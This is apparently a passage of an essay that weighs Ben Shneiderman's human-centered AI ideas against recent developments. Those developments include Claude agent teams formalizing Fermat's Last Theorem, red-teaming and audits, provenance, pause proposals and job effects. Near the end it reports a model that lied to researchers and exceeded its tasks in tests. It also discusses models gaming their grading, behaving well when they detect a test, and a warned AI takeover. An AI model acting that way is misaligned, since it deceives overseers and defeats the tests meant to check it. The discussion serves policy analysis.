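Shah agreed that this was correct about what the machines are, but thought it might understate what they do to people. He thought AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and blur who deserves credit for an idea, because companies deploy these systems as if they had agency. The experiments on flattery support his general point that chatbots change what people believe. Shah added that "supertool" captured his concern well and that he wished he had used the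 word. I'm less sure it does, because it suggests more power for the user, whereas Shah was worried about effects on the user.

In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also reject the view of language models as "isolated tools", because the models influence society. They share Shneiderman's human-centered method and cite him in support of it, but they leave open whether models could collaborate with people "as equal partners".

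White's disagreement is about work too big for one person to direct step by step. In a 2024 article that Shneiderman quotes, White argued that agents can manage complexity by splitting a task into subtasks and assigning them to specialized agents, so users don't have to split it themselves. After the keynote, he wrote that the key question was how to keep people "empowered, in control, learning", and that control was especially interesting now that AI could tackle long, complex tasks. The mock-up offers little help with such tasks because it shapes a single answer, and choosing a tone doesn't help someone supervise a job with thousands of steps.

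### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026, a team at Anthropic gave its agents such a job. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Mathematicians had been translating the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and expected the work to take years. Anthropic announced in September that dozens of Claude agents had finished a complete proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean.

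One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the agents lightly. His mathematical input consisted of occasional remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents behaved much more like teammates of each other than of Peng. They wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's, caught several false ones early and revised their own schedule. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's reasoning, and the second dropped its planned route.

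The agents meet part of Shneiderman's definition of a supertool, because they plainly let people do what they could not have done alone, at least in that time. The project only partly meets his requirement that people direct the tool. Peng set the goal and some priorities, but the agents chose nearly all of the steps. People also shaped the work through Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his colleagues at Columbia University designed. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and they succeeded after the team moved them to this platform. It kept a shared map of which statements depended on which, so any agent could find what still needed proof. Giving the agents a clear view of the whole job closely resembles the solutions Shneiderman favors for human workers.

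Even this contribution soon became less necessary. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the earlier one. People had prepared more material in advance, including a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. During the run, the lead agent assigned the work and received only automatic reminders of the time left. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* presents much the same split as the normal way to work, with people setting the strategy and Claude executing it. Shneiderman rejected this arrangement in 2024.

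The August proof challenges Shneiderman's argument most on the question of responsibility. He holds that people must control a process in order to take responsibility for it. Anthropic could vouch for the proof by relying on checks instead of control over the steps. It had not chosen or even followed most of the 29,511 theorems, but Lean checked them all, and another program confirmed that the final statement was the real theorem.

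Leaving the details to the agents had a drawback. Anthropic acknowledges that the August proof is not yet in a form that could be accepted into Mathlib, the community's shared library of Lean proofs. Lean can certify that a proof is correct, but not that people will find it easy to read or extend. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort at Imperial College London, was more positive and said such proofs were now robust enough to build on.

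Few jobs have a program like Lean that can check the work. Mistakes by the agents Maes defended in 1997 did little harm, since a poor web page wastes only a minute. A lawyer who files a brief written by an agent has neither protection, because a mistake can lose the case and no program can certify the argument. For work like that, Shneiderman's demand that people see and choose the important steps is still reasonable.

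## Checking outputs, tracing sources and assigning responsibility

Suppose the agent's brief cites a court case that never took place. The model's developer could have found this weakness by testing the model before release. The lawyer could find the error by looking up the case. If the brief came with provenance, a record of where its contents came from and how they changed, the lawyer would also see that the citation had no source.

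Shneiderman has written a lot about testing systems, little about checking a single answer and almost nothing about provenance. In the abstract for his March 2025 talk at UNSW, he told users that generative AI is flawed, "so be careful", but didn't explain how to be careful. He told developers that they are responsible for what they implement and should add guardrails and test repeatedly. In the abstract for a talk at Princeton that November, he named red-team tests, expert reviews and continuous improvement as methods.

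### A safety brief for algorithms in general

Shneiderman had already recommended red-team tests as lead author of "Safer Algorithmic Systems", a policy brief from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. ACM (2023) announced the brief on 2 February, two months after ChatGPT came out, but the brief concerns algorithms of every kind and the announcement doesn't mention chatbots.

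The brief states that perfectly safe systems are impossible and calls for safer ones. It recommends research on testing, audit trails and monitoring, and oversight from inside and outside the organization. It also recommends a "safety culture", in which managers lead on safety, hire and train for it, and give it continued attention. Curry (2023), in *ACM Pushes For Safety Culture In Algorithm Design*, noted that the brief takes as its models aviation and medicine, where organizations collect data on mistakes and use it to improve later work.

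Two of the brief's methods come from computer security. In a red-team test, expert users try to break the system. A bug bounty rewards users who report errors that could lead to major failures.

Shneiderman told VentureBeat that he wanted AI to become like civil aviation, which still has risks but is generally safe. He compared the safeguards he wanted to the rigorous review a new food or drug must pass before it reaches the public. He said the effort put into safety should rise with the risk because "we want to avoid the Chernobyl of AI". He also thought safety was good business, since a bad enough failure could ruin a company.

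### Would these measures catch a hallucination?

According to the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Aiha Nguyen of Data & Society, a research institute, discussed a New York City chatbot at a workshop session that Shneiderman co-chaired in June 2024. The city had launched the chatbot to explain the law to businesses, but it gave wrong answers that put the rights of employees and renters at risk.

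Lawyers who know the city's housing and employment rules could have caught many of these answers by red-teaming the chatbot for a week before launch. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) warns, however, that red-teaming finds specific technical vulnerabilities and can't assess the harm a system does once people use it. In New York, much of the harm fell on people who never used the chatbot. As Nguyen pointed out, they would have to know which law was being violated and file a complaint before the law protected them.

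Bug bounties work less well for chatbot errors than for security holes. Someone who finds a security hole can usually demonstrate it again, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question correctly the next time. A bounty also depends on a user noticing the error, and a shopkeeper who asks about the law because he doesn't know it probably won't notice a wrong answer.

Review before release is easier when a product has a specific purpose. Regulators approve a drug for a particular disease, and a reviewer could likewise set a pass mark for a chatbot that only explains city law. According to GovCDOIQ's *ACM Issues TechBrief on the Need for Safer Algorithmic Systems*, the ACM brief describes risks that grow from shopping and search, through hiring and lending, to medicine and transportation, where they become unacceptable. ChatGPT is harder to review because one person might use it in all of these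 areas.

Shneiderman's weekly notes suggest a way around this. In the 77th, he sorted AI systems by level of harm and speed of operation, and in the 79th, he divided applications into six types. He told readers of HCI International's newsletter that he wanted to shift attention from AI as a whole to specific applications and their users. Under this approach, a reviewer would examine the legal chatbot and the medical chatbot separately, even if both ran on the same model.

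Curry suggested the test most relevant to hallucinations: outside testers could check whether a system declines to answer when it lacks enough evidence. Curry gave this as an example, and it may not come from the brief.

### Checking a single answer

Testing can lower a chatbot's error rate, but even if the chatbot is right 99 times out of 100, its user still doesn't know which answer is wrong. At the June 2024 session, David Bates of Harvard worried that people would watch AI less closely as its accuracy improved. He also expected language models to produce medical hallucinations, and said experts were unsure who would be accountable for them.

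*New sources of inaccuracy*, a 2025 framework for studying hallucinations, also treats them as partly a problem of how people read. An authoritative tone may invite trust or shallow reading, and the article calls for help from specialists in human-computer interaction. Shneiderman helped found that field, so it's a little surprising that he offered so few ideas on this problem. His control panel helps users specify what they want but doesn't help them check whether the output is true.

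Another speaker at the session, Missy Cummings of George Mason University, lets students use language models for homework but takes off marks for false citations or misinformation. This makes the user responsible for the result, as Shneiderman wants, and gives them a reason to check it.

### A safety board and annual audits

In a lecture in London in May 2017, Shneiderman called for a national board to oversee high-stakes algorithms, Quartz reported in *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*. His model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane, train and boat accidents in the United States. In the Science Friday radio interview *Can You Hold an Algorithm Accountable?*, he described oversight at the planning stage and, after a disaster, an independent review that everyone could read.

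He made the case again in The Hill on 28 February 2023, less than four weeks after the ACM brief. In the extract in Maryland Today's *UMD Human-Computer Interaction Expert Says Faulty Machine Learning Algorithms Risk Safety*, he asked whether a National Algorithms Safety Board could do for algorithms what the NTSB has done for aviation, or whether an existing agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration, could take on the work. He also asked whether accounting firms could audit algorithms and whether insurers could guide technology companies as they guide builders.

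The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market. Review before release, which Shneiderman had asked for in the VentureBeat interview, requires the power to block a release. An investigating board also needs to hear about failures. Unlike plane crashes, most hallucinations go unreported, so the board would probably learn only of the worst.

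In 2021 Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University led a proposal for independent audits of AI systems, with Shneiderman as second author. UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021) explains that companies would assess and audit their AI systems every year, much as they audit their finances, without waiting for an accident. Insurers could reward good safety records with lower premiums, and governments could write the requirements into law.

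Illinois has since passed a law similar to the 2021 proposal, though nothing indicates that the proposal influenced it. Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028. Falco and Shneiderman wanted audits of AI systems in general, including self-driving cars, so their plan would have applied to many companies that the Illinois law does not cover.

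### No plan for provenance

Shneiderman's overview of his first 100 notes contains no proposal for source links, labels on AI-generated content or watermarks. Neither do the minutes of his June 2024 talk or the abstracts for his 2025 talks. He may have mentioned these measures in a single note, but he didn't highlight them.

The closest thing to provenance in Shneiderman's work is the audit trail, a detailed log of what a system did. The 2021 proposal compares it to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators use to reconstruct a failure. Provenance, by contrast, is for people reading the text or looking at the picture, who have no access to the company's logs.

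According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, US standards work has concentrated on watermarks and cryptographic signatures that show whether AI or a person made something. These could help against fake images and voices but would do little for the lawyer, because a watermark would only confirm that AI wrote the brief. A link to each court decision would be more useful, provided the lawyer read enough of the decision to see whether it supported the argument.

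### Pausing release or pausing training

In spring 2023 Shneiderman backed a pause in spreading ChatGPT but not in developing it. A few weeks earlier, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures, had asked for something close to the reverse:

| | Shneiderman | Open letter |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading chatbots to more users | Pause | No pause requested |
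| Improving existing models | Continue | Continue |
| Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Continue | Pause for at least six months |

The table makes Shneiderman's position look more developed than it was. He stated it in one sentence and didn't mention the letter, the length of the pause or who would enforce it. He also didn't explain whether people already using ChatGPT would lose access. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, but Fortune (2023) noted that the letter didn't explain how anyone would verify compliance.

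Shneiderman's pause addressed his worries about hallucinations, fabrications and abusive language, which hurt people only when they use the product. The letter's signatories also feared losing control of more powerful systems, so they wanted companies to pause building them. Apart from the pause, they went further than he did in one respect by asking for provenance and watermarking as well as audits and liability for harm.

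In September 2026, OpenAI did something like what Shneiderman wanted when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. There is no sign that Shneiderman's advice influenced the decision.

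The episode supports his confidence in testing before release. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, and the ACM brief had also asked for independent oversight. The University of Virginia's *Charting a safer path for AI*, an account of the National Academies workshops, reports the same call for independent checks before and after deployment. The model's unwanted behavior also appeared during development, and Shneiderman's pause would have allowed development to continue.

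### Catastrophe and the goal of general intelligence

According to the PSW Science minutes of his June 2024 talk, Shneiderman listed the risks of generative AI as fake images and voices, harm to democracy, mass surveillance and cybercrime. He said that AI is not more dangerous than nuclear weapons, though the minutes record no argument for this view, and added that he would rather spend his time designing AI with positive outcomes.

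Shneiderman was enthusiastic about *How AI Fails Us* (2021), a paper by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues. Siddarth and colleagues call artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or outperforms people at most tasks, a "poorly defined" goal. They fault the leading laboratories for measuring machines against people and valuing machines that work without them. They also argue that pursuing AGI concentrates power, because laboratories put ever more money into the machine and involve ever fewer people. Microsoft, for example, invested $1 billion through OpenAI in a single year to develop GPT-3, with a staff of about 150. They prefer technology that helps people cooperate, such as Wikipedia, which is close to Shneiderman's preference for tools that enhance human abilities.

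The criticism gives researchers a reason to pursue a different goal, but it doesn't show that the machines they are building are safe. A system can do great damage without meeting any definition of general intelligence.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control.

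A model that games its grading could count as "flawed software", one of the three AI threats that Shneiderman recognized, and some of his measures would help. OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra trying to deceive people. Independent auditors would add protection, because a company racing its competitors has a reason to overlook a bad result. But a model that has learned to game its grading may also behave well whenever it detects a test, and a red team would then approve it.

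The aviation model has a more basic weakness here. Flying became safe partly because investigators learned from repeated crashes. Nobody could investigate a successful AI takeover, so a safety board could learn only from smaller failures beforehand. Christiano's warning is a forecast that may prove wrong, but Shneiderman's measures are a poor fit for a disaster that can happen only once. A pause on release also wouldn't stop a disaster that began inside a laboratory.

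### Jobs

Shneiderman was just as confident about employment, telling the June 2024 audience that job loss was not a realistic risk of AI. When an audience member asked about wages, he agreed that AI would probably reduce jobs and pay in some fields, but expected larger markets and higher demand to produce gains elsewhere that would "greatly outweigh the losses".

*How AI Fails Us* is less reassuring. It uses work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, one of its authors, and Pascual Restrepo that distinguishes the tasks machines take over from the new tasks they create for people. In the United States, the two effects were roughly in balance from 1947 to 1987, but over the next three decades machines displaced labor faster than new tasks appeared, and workers' share of income fell. Workers' share of income doesn't measure the number of jobs, but Shneiderman's forecast covered both income and jobs.

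So far the job figures are closer to his view. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). This comparison makes AI's effect on employment look better than it is, because the layoff count omits people whom companies never hired. Many of the construction jobs will also end when the data centers are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to get one.
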